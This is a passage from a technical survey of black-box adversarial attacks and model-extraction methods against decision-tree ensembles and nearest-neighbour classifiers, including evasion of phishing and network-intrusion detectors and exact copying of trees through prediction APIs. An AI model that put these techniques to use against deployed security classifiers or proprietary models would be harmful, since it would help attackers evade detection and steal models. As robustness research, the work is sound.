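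HopSkipJump's convergence theorem assumes a twice-differentiable score whose gradient never vanishes on the boundary. A tree's score has no such gradient, but the attack uses only the score's sign, so on a single face a smooth function with the same sign, such as x₁ − 3, can replace the tree's score and the theorem applies. This substitution fails at corners, because the boundary of a smooth function with a nonzero gradient has no corners. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only convergence to a stationary point, where the line to the original input meets the boundary at a right angle. There may be several such points at very different distances from the original.

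### Why the search stalls

Add a second misclassified region to the one-split tree, so that the label also flips where x₁ is below −1 and x₂ is above 2. The nearest adversarial example is now at the corner (−1, 2), at a distance of √5, or about 2.24. The point (3, 0) is still at distance 3. Between them, the boundary distance g changes like this:

| Angle from the x₁ axis | Boundary distance |
|---|---|
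| 0° | 3.00 |
| 60° | 6.00 |
| 80° | 17.28 |
| 90° | no boundary |
| 100° | 5.76 |
| 116.6° | 2.24 |
| 150° | 4.00 |
| 180° to 270° | no boundary |

An attack that starts near the x₁ axis ends at distance 3. OPT finds that g has no slope there. Sign-OPT's probes on both sides return the original label, which indicates that turning either way increases the distance to the boundary. HopSkipJump estimates the normal as (1, 0), steps outward along the axis and returns to (3, 0). To reach the better region, any of these attacks would have to turn through directions in which the boundary is much farther away, and then through one with no boundary.

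The Boundary Attack could in principle jump the gap, because the circle of radius 3 passes through the second region between 109° and 138°. But the jump would have to be 4.9 long, and the attack shortens its moves when they fail. RayS does escape this trap, because reversing the sign of x₁ takes it from (3, 3) to (−3, 3), which is inside the second region. It can still get stuck when reaching the better region requires several sign changes at once and no single block contains exactly the features that need to change.

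Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an ensemble of three trees on a 25-by-25 square, using the l1 norm. Their attack begins in a misclassified box where x₁ runs from 0 to 3 and x₂ from 0 to 2. The original input lies above and to the right. At the box's upper right corner, raising either feature past its threshold restores the original label, so a search that looks only at nearby points stops there. From a second point, a, the boundary leads to a closer adversarial example, b, but the path goes through (5, 10), which is farther from the original than a is, so an attack that accepts only improvements never takes it.

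Nearest-neighbour classifiers have the same kind of trap. Suppose a 1-NN model stores an example with the original label at the origin, where the input also lies, and two examples of another class at (6, 0) and (−4, 0). The Voronoi cell around the input is the strip between x₁ = −2 and x₁ = 3, because each edge lies halfway between two stored examples. A search that starts towards (6, 0) stops at distance 3, although the opposite edge is only 2 away. The strip has no boundary above or below, so no boundary connects the two edges. In real data, other cells of the original class usually fill such gaps, and the search would have to go around them.

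Voronoi faces can meet at any angle, so the estimate at a corner depends on how wide the misclassified region is there. A search can get stuck at a local minimum in the l2 norm, which must be the closest point to the input in some misclassified region. Each convex region has only one such point, so a 1-NN model can have at most one local minimum for each stored example of another class. A tree ensemble also has at most one per misclassified region, but it can have vastly more regions.

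### Restarts

One remedy is to run the attack from several starting points and keep the best result. In the two-region tree, half of all directions lead the search to distance 3, a quarter lead to 2.24, and the remaining quarter never meet a boundary. If ten random starts all meet a boundary, there is a 98% chance that at least one leads to the nearest adversarial example.

A random ray is much less likely to enter the nearest region when the input must cross many thresholds to get there. If those thresholds are on ten features, the ray enters the region only if all ten change in the right direction, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. A hundred restarts have less than a 10% chance of including such a ray, although a search that starts elsewhere may still reach the region through other regions.

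Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *BOSH*, measured how much the starting point matters by running Sign-OPT from about 400 random directions on one MNIST image. The final l2 distortions ranged from 1.36 to 1.55 against a neural network and from about 0.5 to 1.5 against a GBDT, so an unlucky run on the GBDT could overstate the robustness radius by a factor of three or more. The result comes from a single image, but it makes any measurement based on one run per input hard to trust. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image against a neural network, and it ended in two different minima at similar distances.

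### BOSH

Running an attack 30 times takes about 30 times as many queries. BOSH avoids most of these queries by abandoning poor runs early and using the results so far to choose new directions. It runs on top of an existing attack such as OPT or Sign-OPT.

The attack begins with a pool of random directions, typically 30, and runs the underlying attack on each for a fixed number of iterations. It then drops the worst part of the pool, half by default, which is called successive halving. The number of iterations before each cut matters because a cut may discard a run that starts badly but would have ended well. Xiao and colleagues tuned this number on a few images per dataset and increased it as the attack went on.

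Bayesian optimisation then supplies replacements. The program records every direction visited and its boundary distance, including those from abandoned runs. It splits the record into the best 20% and the remaining 80% and fits a smooth probability density to each part. It then draws 100 candidates from the density of good directions and keeps the one where that density is highest relative to the other. (The paper's description of this step specifies the lowest ratio, but its proof shows that the highest is correct.) The program adds the new direction to the pool, and the underlying attack improves it further. The first directions are random, so Bayesian optimisation starts only after the first cut. In most runs, the best final direction came from these replacements rather than the original pool.

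Xiao and colleagues compared the options on an MNIST neural network, with Sign-OPT as the underlying attack:

| Method | Starting directions | Average l2 distortion | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 1 | 1.07 | 25,456 |
| Plain restarts | 30 | 0.98 | 771,283 |
| Plain restarts | 100 | 0.91 | 2,567,382 |
| Successive halving only | 30 | 0.99 | 161,183 |
| BOSH | 30 | 0.91 | 252,014 |
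| BOSH | 100 | 0.87 | 829,865 |

BOSH with 30 directions matched 100 plain restarts with about a tenth of the queries, though it still used ten times as many as a single run. Successive halving alone saved queries but did not improve distortion over plain restarts, so the improvement came from the new directions.

For trees, Xiao and colleagues used OPT as the underlying attack and the two LightGBM models from the OPT paper. They report the average distortion and the share of attacks that stayed below a fixed limit:

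| Model | OPT | OPT with BOSH | Limit | Below limit, OPT | Below limit, BOSH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 0.169 | 0.103 | 0.15 | 52% | 81% |
| MNIST | 0.952 | 0.722 | 0.8 | 49% | 79% |

On HIGGS, BOSH reduced the average by 39%. This partly answers a question left open by OPT's result of 0.17 on this model, which was far above the minimum.

The MNIST result is less convincing. Cheng and colleagues had reported 0.55 for OPT on a model with the same settings and accuracy, which is better than BOSH's 0.722. Different test images or a poorer choice of starting directions could explain why OPT did worse in the BOSH comparison. If the starting directions were poorer, some of BOSH's gain would only reflect a weak baseline.

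Xiao and colleagues give no query counts for the tree experiments, so they show the tenfold saving only for one neural network. Trees might benefit more, since single runs on them vary so much, but the fitted densities may be less useful when good directions form many small clusters. The tree experiments also do not cover nearest-neighbour classifiers.

Zhang and colleagues later varied the number of starting points for Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump from 1 to 40 on tree ensembles. They note that more starts can lower the distortion, but that computation grows in proportion to the number of starts. In their main comparison, both attacks had one start per input, while the white-box method had 20. The comparison therefore tested both attacks without multiple starts, the remedy that BOSH had shown to matter most on trees.

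### Later hard-label attacks

Most newer methods aim to use fewer queries on images. *BO-DBA* (Zhang and Yu, 2023) uses Bayesian optimisation for the whole search. It describes each direction by a short list of numbers, which a generator expands into an image-sized pattern, and fits a statistical model to the boundary distances measured so far. Because the method doesn't follow the boundary, gaps between regions don't block it. It converged within 200 queries on two ImageNet networks, where OPT and HopSkipJump needed more than 15,000 to reach the same distortion. The generator relies on patterns that suit images. A table with 28 columns might not need a generator, but Zhang and Yu tested neither trees nor nearest-neighbour models.

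*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) builds on RayS, which runs a binary search of about ten queries whenever it finds a better direction. ADBA instead compares two candidate directions by querying both at the same distance. If only one of the two points is misclassified, that direction has the closer boundary, and the attack doesn't have to measure the exact distance. Otherwise it tries a larger or smaller distance. If a fraction *a* of directions reach the boundary within the chosen distance, two independent directions give different results with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*). This probability peaks at one half when the chosen distance is the median distance to the boundary. A comparison then takes an average of two attempts, or four queries. In the experiments, it took between 3.4 and 3.9 queries.

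On six ImageNet networks, the median version of ADBA succeeded on at least 99.5% of images within an l-infinity distortion of 0.05. It averaged between 198 and 686 queries, against 470 to 1,244 for RayS. Wang and colleagues tested no tree or nearest-neighbour models. On a tree, ADBA's comparison at a single distance can miss a nearer box, as the one-query checks in Sign-OPT and RayS can. ADBA also has no random element, so an attacker who wants a restart to give a different answer on the same input has to change the starting direction by hand.

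Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, argue that earlier work put too little effort into choosing that starting direction. Their attack derives the direction from the frequencies present in the image before sending any query. They tested it on a wide range of image models, including commercial services, but the method does not carry over directly to tabular data, which has no spatial frequencies.

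Two recent papers tested hard-label attacks on tabular data. *Boundary on the Table* introduces an attack designed for tables and runs it on classical classifiers. Rajhans and Khawarev ran HopSkipJump on boosted trees and random forests trained on security data.

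## Attacks that use scores, and why finite differences fail on trees

An attacker who can see a tree's scores usually learns nothing from comparing those of two almost identical inputs, but can learn a lot by making large random changes to an input.

### A gradient from pairs of queries

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, adapted Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack to networks that return only class probabilities. The attack looks for an input x near the original x₀ that minimises

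‖x − x₀‖² + c · L(x), with L(x) = max { log F_y(x) − max log F_i(x), 0 }

Here F_y is the probability of the current label, the inner maximum is over the other classes, and c sets the balance between keeping the change small and changing the label. For a two-class GBDT that turns its score into a probability with the logistic function, the difference of logarithms is the score or its negative, depending on the current label. The small phishing GBDT gives (0.4, 0.1) a score of −1.3, so the loss there is 1.3.

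ZOO has no access to the gradient of L, so it estimates the slope along each feature i from two queries:

ĝ = [L(x + h·e) − L(x − h·e)] / 2h

The vector e is 1 for feature i and 0 elsewhere, and h is 0.0001 in all of the paper's experiments. Estimating the full gradient for a 64 by 64 pixel colour image would take 24,576 queries, so ZOO picks a random batch of features, estimates the slopes for only those features, and updates the features before picking the next batch. On image networks, it was about as effective as the white-box attack it is based on. Chen and colleagues say ZOO could in principle attack any other classifier that returns probabilities.

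On the small GBDT, the slope estimates for the score at (0.4, 0.1) depend on h like this:

| Step h | Estimate for x₁ | Estimate for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 3.64 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.78 | 1.08 |

The zeros are exact because both queries reach the same leaves, so the program adds the same numbers twice. The estimate for x₁ stays at zero until h exceeds 0.1, the distance to the split at 0.5. It then jumps to its highest value and shrinks as h grows, because the same score change of 0.8 is divided by a longer distance. An estimate such as 3.64 therefore doesn't match the model's slope at any point.

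The distance term in the objective doesn't change the input either, because ZOO starts at the original input, where the squared distance is at its minimum and has zero slope. Since every gradient estimate is zero, ZOO returns the original input.

A trained ensemble has many more thresholds, but a step of 0.0001 rarely reaches one. If a feature runs from 0 to 1 and the model splits it at 50 evenly spread values, there is about a 1% chance that one of them lies between the two queries.

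### Forests and vote shares

A random forest's probability also changes in steps, but the steps are small and there are often more of them. In a forest of 100 trees, no single tree can change the average by more than 0.01. Each tree trains on a different random sample of the data, so the trees split the same feature at slightly different values.

Suppose all 100 trees split x₁ at thresholds 0.001 apart, from 0.45 to 0.55, and each tree's output goes from 0 to 1 at its threshold. At x₁ = 0.47, a step of h = 0.01 in each direction spans 20 thresholds. The probability changes by 0.2 over a distance of 0.02, giving a slope of 10, which matches the overall trend. With h = 0.0001, four estimates in five are zero and the fifth is 50. These also average 10, but any single one is badly wrong. At x₁ = 0.4, both step sizes give zero.

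Averaging does not help here, because dividing a sum by 100 makes the steps smaller without adding any. A boosted ensemble with equally dense thresholds would be just as easy to follow.

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier can return the share of the k neighbours that belong to each class, and each share has only k + 1 possible values. Suppose k = 3 and there is a single feature, with phishing examples stored at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and legitimate ones at 0.6 and 0.7. An input at 0.25 has a phishing share of 1. Moving it past 0.35 replaces the neighbour at 0.1 with the one at 0.6, and the share drops to 2/3. Past 0.45, the example at 0.7 replaces the one at 0.2, the share drops to 1/3 and the label flips. An attacker who sees scores can detect progress at 0.35, while one who sees only labels detects no change until 0.45. For k = 1, the share is always 0 or 1, so it adds no information beyond the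 label.

Between these points the share is flat, so small finite differences fail here as they do on trees. The exception is k-NN models that weight each neighbour by the inverse of its distance, because their scores vary continuously and have a usable slope. ZOO's logarithm is also a problem, because a k-NN model or a forest can give a class a probability of exactly zero, which makes the loss infinite.

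### Random search

Random search needs no slope, because it changes the input at random, queries the model, and keeps the change if the loss has fallen. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known version for images. The attacker sets a limit ε on the l-infinity distortion and starts by shifting every pixel up or down by ε in vertical stripes. Each iteration picks a square at a random position and sets the change in each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε. The attack stops as soon as the label changes.

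The squares shrink during the search. With 10,000 queries available, each square's share of the image halves after 10 queries, again after 50, and six more times by query 8,000.

The length of the moves is what matters for trees. A pixel that flips moves 2ε, from one end of its permitted range to the other, and the new score reflects every split it has crossed. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that black-box attacks based on finite differences can fail when a model's gradients are uninformative, and that their attack does not use finite differences. They chose squares and stripes because convolutional networks are sensitive to such patterns, but a square has no meaning in a table, because the columns have no spatial layout.

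Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, had already built a simpler random search for boosted trees, because they needed a fast way to generate adversarial training examples. Their Cube attack works as follows:

1. Each feature independently gets a change of −2ε, 0 or +2ε. By default, half the features get a nonzero change.
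2. The program cuts every feature back to within ε of its original value, so a feature that moves always ends at the edge of its range.
3. It queries the model and keeps the new point only if the margin, the score in favour of the original label, is strictly lower.

The small GBDT shows how this search differs from ZOO. With ε = 0.25, x₁ can rise to 0.65 and x₂ to 0.35. Raising x₁ alone reduces the margin from 1.3 to 0.5, so the program keeps that change. A later proposal that raises x₂ and leaves x₁ unchanged brings the margin to −0.2 and flips the label. Each proposal raises a given feature with probability 1/4, so the search takes eight queries on average. If a proposal raises only x₂ at the start, the margin stays at 1.3 and the program discards the change.

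The score lets Cube find the two changes one at a time. If the score stayed the same until several features had changed together, Cube would have to propose all those changes at once, which for five features would happen in about one proposal in a thousand.

Cube can also jump over an adversarial example. If the label were "legitimate" only for x₁ between 0.5 and 0.6, a move from 0.4 to 0.65 would skip that range, although a smaller limit of 0.15 would reach 0.55, inside it. Andriushchenko and Hein consider such cases unlikely when ε is small.

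### ZOO and Square Attack on security data

Rajhans and Khawarev ran ZOO, Square Attack and HopSkipJump on random forests and XGBoost models trained on four datasets. One describes phishing and legitimate web addresses. The others describe network traffic: UNSW-NB15 covers general network intrusions, NF-ToN-IoT covers internet-connected devices, and HIKARI-2021 covers encrypted connections. Their robustness index is the accuracy under attack, averaged over distortion limits ε from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature:

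RI = (1/0.3) ∫ Acc(ε) dε

They approximate the integral from ten values of ε. A model that no attack can affect has an index equal to its ordinary accuracy.

| Dataset (features) | Model | Accuracy without attack | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (48) | Forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Phishing (48) | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 (43) | Forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
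| UNSW-NB15 (43) | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (10) | Forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (10) | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 (83) | Forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
| HIKARI-2021 (83) | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

On every dataset, XGBoost looks more robust than the forest under ZOO. Under Square Attack the order reverses on three of the four, and XGBoost's index falls by more than 0.5 on all of them. (The paper's discussion also gives 0.949 for ZOO against the UNSW-NB15 forest. A separate experiment in the same paper has 0.809, so the table's 0.806 is probably correct.)

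ZOO can be misleading when used to compare models. Rajhans and Khawarev enlarged the phishing training data by a quarter with Square Attack examples and retrained XGBoost. The index rose from 0.372 to 0.755 under Square Attack but fell from 0.977 to 0.928 under ZOO. A developer relying on ZOO would have chosen the original model, which Square Attack breaks far more often.

### How well the gap holds up

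Across the four datasets, ZOO had between 220 and 1,680 queries per input at each ε and Square Attack had 150, so unequal budgets don't explain the gap.

The index values in the table come from single runs on 300 inputs. Rajhans and Khawarev repeated the comparison between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost with five random seeds, which also changed the train-test split. The average gap was between 0.53 and 0.58 on each dataset, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035, so chance does not explain it. They did not repeat the HopSkipJump comparison with multiple seeds.

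HopSkipJump's results are less certain. It ran on only 120 inputs, which gives each accuracy a sampling error of up to about 0.05. The difference between 0.805 and 0.793 for the phishing forest could therefore be noise, but the difference between 0.653 and 0.362 for XGBoost is too large to be. The attack also used only 20 random vectors to estimate the boundary's normal, where its designers start with 100. On a flat face, an estimate from 20 vectors has a cosine of about 0.76 with the true normal for 10 features, but only 0.46 for 48 features and 0.37 for 83. HopSkipJump came close to Square Attack against both models only on the dataset with 10 features. The comparison is weak evidence of how it would do with its usual settings.

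Rajhans and Khawarev also tested whether ZOO simply needed more queries. On the phishing data, XGBoost's index stayed at 0.970 as they increased the share of features with estimated slopes from 12% to 100%, and at 0.920 as they increased the number of steps from 20 to 200. The forest's index fell slightly in both tests, from 0.957 to 0.926 and from 0.843 to 0.820. On UNSW-NB15, however, covering all the features reduced XGBoost's index from 0.964 to 0.852, although ZOO was still much less effective than Square Attack. Their conclusion that a larger budget cannot make ZOO effective against XGBoost holds for the phishing data but is too strong as a general claim.

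Their explanation for the forests is weaker still. They attribute ZOO's greater success to smoother boundaries from averaging, but they did not measure smoothness. The phishing and UNSW-NB15 forests had 200 trees of depth up to 12, while the other two had 100 trees of depth up to 8. ZOO did the most damage to the smaller forests, which should have had fewer steps. This doesn't support the explanation, though the datasets differ in too many ways for the comparison to be conclusive. They also suggest that ZOO does better when there are few features, because the forest's index was only 0.679 on NF-ToN-IoT. But the index was even lower on HIKARI-2021, which has 83 features.

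### What follows without the experiment

If no feature has a threshold within h of its current value, every slope estimate is exactly zero and ZOO cannot move the input. This follows from the definition of a tree, so it holds for fragile and robust models alike, and high accuracy under ZOO is not evidence of robustness in that case. The argument doesn't show that XGBoost is vulnerable, which Square Attack established, or how often a trained model has a threshold within h of a feature's value.

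Rajhans and Khawarev's experiment also departs from this simple picture. They used a variant of ZOO that compares L(x + h·e) with L(x) and moves each feature according to the sign of the difference. They describe the resulting moves on XGBoost as random noise, because the differences are near zero. But a difference of exactly zero has no sign, so the attack should leave that feature unchanged.

Their measurements show that it did not always do so. They tracked how ZOO's changes affected TreeSHAP, a method that divides a tree model's output among the input features, and found large shifts on XGBoost. A TreeSHAP value can change only if the input crosses a split, so some of the changed inputs must have done so. Either some finite differences were not zero, or the program moved features whose difference was zero. In both cases the attack moved inputs, but mostly in directions that didn't change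 the label.

### Whether a larger step would help

The tests with more queries varied only the numbers of features and steps, although h is the obvious thing to vary. Rajhans and Khawarev give no value for h. Software packages differ widely from the original. For example, the documented default in Holistic AI's *holisticai.robustness.attackers.ZooAttack* is 0.2, which is 2,000 times the original value. Two studies that both report "ZOO" results on a tree model may therefore have run very different attacks.

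A larger step changes the result on the small GBDT. With h = 0.15, ZOO finds the split on x₁ and moves past it, but stalls because x₂ has to rise by more than 0.2 to reach the next useful split. With h = 0.25, the estimate for x₂ becomes 1.4 once x₁ has passed 0.5, and the attack can reach the other label.

With h this large, the attack compares the scores at two distant points and picks the better one instead of estimating a slope, which is closer to random search than to gradient descent. If h equals the distortion limit ε, the two queries test both ends of the feature's permitted range. In an ensemble of stumps, which are trees with a single split, each feature contributes to the score independently, so testing both ends of all 48 phishing features would identify the best combination of ends exactly. This would take 97 queries, including one for the original input, which is a tenth of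 the number ZOO was allowed.

Deeper trees make features interact, as x₁ and x₂ do in the example, so the attacker has to repeat the test after each move. A large step can jump over a narrow region, and ZOO's symmetric formula returns zero when the score changes by the same amount on both sides. If h is larger than ε, splits that the attacker is not allowed to reach also affect the estimate. A well-chosen step would probably narrow the gap between ZOO and Square Attack considerably, but the published experiments don't show by how much.

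### False and genuine robustness

In *SHIELD-IDS*, Zaman and Shahzad (2026) added XGBoost and LightGBM models to a system that detects network attacks, arguing that step-shaped predictions make these models "structurally opaque to gradient-based adversaries". They tested the system with the fast gradient sign method, aimed at its neural network, and with ZOO, aimed at its random forest. Neither attack targeted the boosted trees, and both rely on exact or estimated gradients. The system's accuracy under these attacks was 84.5% on one dataset, but this result provides almost no evidence of how it would perform against random search.

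Random search can overstate robustness too. Andriushchenko and Hein ran Cube for 20 steps after each training round, starting each time from the previous perturbation. Cube produced a 59.1% error rate on an ordinary GBDT for handwritten digits, while an exact attack reached 90.7%.

Tree models can be more robust than the four security datasets suggest. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, attacked a random forest and an XGBoost model trained on CIC-IDS2017, another network-traffic dataset. The attack tried moving each feature up and down by ε and kept every change that lowered the model's score for malicious traffic. With ε at half a standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, the forest still detected 99.8% of malicious flows and XGBoost 99.3%. The same attack reduced a convolutional network's detection rate to 18.7%, so it was not weak in general.

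This attack tries only the ends of each range, so it can skip splits in a tree. Zaro therefore added a search that reads the model's thresholds and tries values on either side of each one, up to 24 per feature. The detection rates hardly changed. An exact solver proved that at least 98.8% of the tested flows could not evade the forest within the limit, and at least 99.3% could not evade XGBoost.

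The attacker in this study had less freedom than the one in Rajhans and Khawarev's. It could change only 42 of the 82 features, because a sender doesn't control how the victim's server replies. Zaro suspects that the trees rely heavily on the other 40, but did not test this. The detectors also used an alarm threshold that let through 99% of benign traffic, which may be harder to get under than an even split between the classes.

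Rajhans and Khawarev counted errors in both directions, including benign traffic that an attack made look malicious. On NF-ToN-IoT, where half the flows are benign, accuracy under Square Attack levelled off near 50%. An attack that flipped the prediction for every flow in one class and none in the other would produce the same accuracy, so this figure doesn't show which class was vulnerable.

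## Copying the model first, and how many queries that takes

Hard-label and score-based attacks start over on every input, so changing a hundred predictions takes about a hundred times as many queries as changing one. Another approach is to use one set of queries to build a copy of the model, then attack this substitute instead of the target.

The copy can be a different kind of model from the target. A neural network trained on a forest's predictions has a gradient even though the forest has none, so the usual gradient attacks work on the network. An adversarial example transfers if both the copy and the target misclassify it.

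### Transfer between types of model

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested whether adversarial examples transfer between five kinds of classifier for MNIST digits: a neural network, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM), a decision tree and 1-NN. They trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Examples crafted on one logistic regression fooled the others more than 94% of the time, and the transfer rate between neural networks was at least 49%. Transfer was weaker between trees and between nearest-neighbour models.

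They then trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 training digits and tried every model's adversarial examples on every other model. The decision tree was the easiest target, misclassifying 47.20% to 89.29% of the examples depending on which model they came from, including 87.42% of those crafted on logistic regression. The neural network misclassified 0.82% to 38.27%, and 1-NN also resisted examples from other models fairly well.

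These changes were large. The gradient attacks could move each pixel by up to 0.25, and the average l1 norm of the change was 11.5%. If that figure is the mean change per pixel, the l2 distortion was at least 3.2, about six times the 0.55 that OPT reached on a boosted model for the same digits. Changes that large cross many thresholds, so a single tree might misclassify many of the images even if the changes were random. The paper has no control with random changes, so it doesn't show how much of the effect is transfer. The changes crafted on the tree were about eleven times smaller than the others, which makes their transfer rates hard to compare.

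### Training a substitute on the target's answers

All the models in the transfer test learned from real training data with correct labels. An attacker who can only query the target has to build a training set from its answers. Papernot and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. Query the target on 100 digits to get their labels.
2. Train a substitute on the labelled digits.
3. Make a new image from each existing one by moving every pixel by 0.1, in the direction given by the sign of the substitute's gradient for the target's label.
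4. Query the target on the new images, add them to the training set, and return to step 2.

The training set doubles in each round, so ten rounds take 102,400 queries. A cheaper version extends only 400 randomly chosen images per round after the third, which reduces the total to 3,600. Another variant reverses the direction of the pixel changes every three rounds. The table gives the percentage of test digits on which a neural-network substitute agreed with its target:

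| Target | Basic method | With reversals | With reversals and fewer queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 78.01 | 89.28 | 82.90 |
| Logistic regression | 82.17 | 89.16 | 83.33 |
| Linear SVM | 79.68 | 83.79 | 77.22 |
| Decision tree | 62.75 | 61.10 | 48.62 |
| 1-NN | 81.83 | 85.67 | 82.46 |

The substitute imitated 1-NN almost as well as it imitated another neural network, but it imitated the tree poorly. Logistic regression was an even worse substitute for the tree, agreeing with it on at most 42% of ordinary digits. Yet the tree had been the easiest model to fool with transferred examples, so agreement on ordinary digits is a poor guide to whether an attack will transfer.

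Papernot and colleagues never ran the whole attack, from queries to transferred examples, on a model known to be a tree or a nearest-neighbour classifier. They ran it on digit classifiers they had trained through Amazon's and Google's prediction services. With 800 queries and pixel changes of up to 0.3, examples made using a logistic-regression substitute fooled Amazon's model on 96.19% of images and Google's on 88.94%. Amazon's model turned out to be logistic regression too, and Google did not disclose its model type, so neither result is strong evidence about trees or nearest neighbours.

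### Recovering one tree, threshold by threshold

A tree consists of a finite list of thresholds and leaf values, so an attacker can try to recover it exactly instead of training an imitation. *BarkBeetle* (2025), a paper on extracting trees by inducing hardware faults, calls a copy functionally equivalent if it behaves identically, or nearly so, on any input. It distinguishes this from matching the target's accuracy, which is easier because the copy doesn't have to make the same mistakes as the target.

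*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) shows how to recover a decision tree when each answer identifies the leaf that the input reached. Prediction services rarely report the leaf directly, but many returned a precise confidence value with each label, which can often identify the leaf because different leaves often have different values.

The attacker varies one feature at a time, holding the others fixed. If the two ends of the feature's range fall in different leaves, a binary search finds the threshold between them. If both ends fall in the same leaf, there is no threshold on that line, because a leaf's box is convex. Each new leaf gives the attacker another starting point.

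In the three-leaf phishing tree, leaf A covers x₁ ≤ 0.5. Beyond that threshold, leaf B covers x₂ ≤ 0.3 and leaf C the rest. Suppose that the attacker starts at (0.4, 0.1), reuses every earlier answer, and wants each threshold to within 0.001:

| Step | New queries |
|---|---|
| Query the starting point, in leaf A | 1 |
| Query both ends of x₁ and search for the threshold at 0.5 | 12 |
| Query both ends of x₂, which are both in leaf A | 2 |
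| From (1, 0.1) in leaf B, query both ends of x₂ and search for the threshold at 0.3 | 12 |
| From (1, 1) in leaf C, query x₁ = 0 and search for the threshold at 0.5 | 11 |

That makes 38 queries. The last search finds a threshold the attacker has already seen, but in a larger tree, leaf C might end at a different one. For m leaves and d numerical features with a range of b, Tramèr and colleagues prove a bound of O(m²·d·log(b/ε)) queries at precision ε. For this tree, the expression inside the O comes to about 180.

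Without leaf identifiers, the method fails on this tree. Leaves A and B both have the label "phishing", so the starting point and both ends of each feature's range all return "phishing". After these five queries, the attacker would conclude that the tree has a single leaf. The label changes only when both features pass their thresholds, and an attacker who varies one feature at a time from this starting point never tests that combination.

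Tramèr and colleagues tested the attack on trees that users of the BigML service had published. They also tried a variant that leaves some features blank. BigML's trees stop at the first node that tests a missing feature and return that node's answer, so the attacker can recover the tree from the root down. Four of their eight results show the range:

| Tree | Features | Leaves | Distinct identifiers | Queries | Queries with blank features |
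|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 11 | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 1,150 |
| Steak Survey | 12 | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 4,013 |
| Bitcoin Price | 7 | 155 | 155 | 31,956 | 7,390 |
| IRS Tax Patterns | 31 | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 29,609 |

The copies agreed with the originals on every tested input, except for the copy of the Steak Survey tree. Many leaves in that tree share an identifier, and without queries that left features blank, the attack missed so many of them that its copy matched the original on only 86.40% of random inputs. Rounding confidence values to three or four decimal places makes shared identifiers more common, which severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees.

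Tramèr and colleagues did not try to extract trees from labels alone. According to *TrEEStealer* (2026), a later query attack that relaxes their assumptions needs even more queries and improves accuracy only slightly.

They did not test ensembles either, but suspected that an attacker could obtain only a coarse approximation of one. A boosted model's score could identify the leaf tuple, but there are far too many leaf tuples to visit. *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (2023) describes the number of constant regions as exponential in the size of the forest. Boosted stumps are an exception because each stump tests only one feature. The score is therefore a sum of one function per feature, and an attacker who sees scores can map each function separately. The main complication is that the attacker can miss two splits with opposite effects if both lie between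 queried points with equal scores.

### Proven query counts for trees

Black, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions*, study an attacker who has a pool of n candidate inputs and wants the target's answer for all of them. They assume that every leaf has its own label, which amounts to having leaf identifiers. Several points with the same label then determine the label of every pool point in the smallest box around them. A simple method queries random points whose labels are still uncertain and fills in these boxes as it goes. For k leaves and d features, its expected number of queries is at most

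4kd · ln(1 + n/(2kd))

With 100 leaves, 28 features and a million candidate inputs, that is about 58,000 queries.

For trees with a fixed number of leaves, Black and colleagues prove that a better method needs on the order of d + log n queries, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their upper bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of leaves, so it is useful only for small trees.

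These bounds don't apply to most classifiers, which have far fewer labels than leaves. For example, a tree with three leaves might label every input in a row of 1,000 "phishing" except one in the middle leaf. An attacker who sees only labels may need 999 queries to find the exception. If the attacker sees a different identifier for each leaf, the inputs at the two ends of the row return different answers, and a binary search finds the exception in about a dozen queries. Black and colleagues note that trees with two labels can need on the order of n queries.

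### Exact copies from counterfactual explanations

Some services explain a decision with a counterfactual, a similar input that gets a different outcome. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant how much more income they would have needed. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, show that an attacker can use these counterfactuals to copy trees and forests exactly, provided that each one is the nearest input with another label.

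One attack queries the centre of the input space and receives its label and the nearest counterfactual. Each feature that differs between the two points gives a threshold, and the attack divides the space there. It repeats this in each part, requesting only counterfactuals within that part. If a part contains none, all its points have the same label, and the attack treats it as a leaf.

On the phishing tree, the first query is at (0.5, 0.5), and the counterfactual lies just across x₁ = 0.5. The left half has no counterfactual, so it needs no further queries. The right half's centre is (0.75, 0.5), and the counterfactual is at x₂ = 0.3. Two more queries show that the remaining parts are leaves. The attack takes five queries, and it doesn't need leaf identifiers because the service finds the combination of changes that alters the label.

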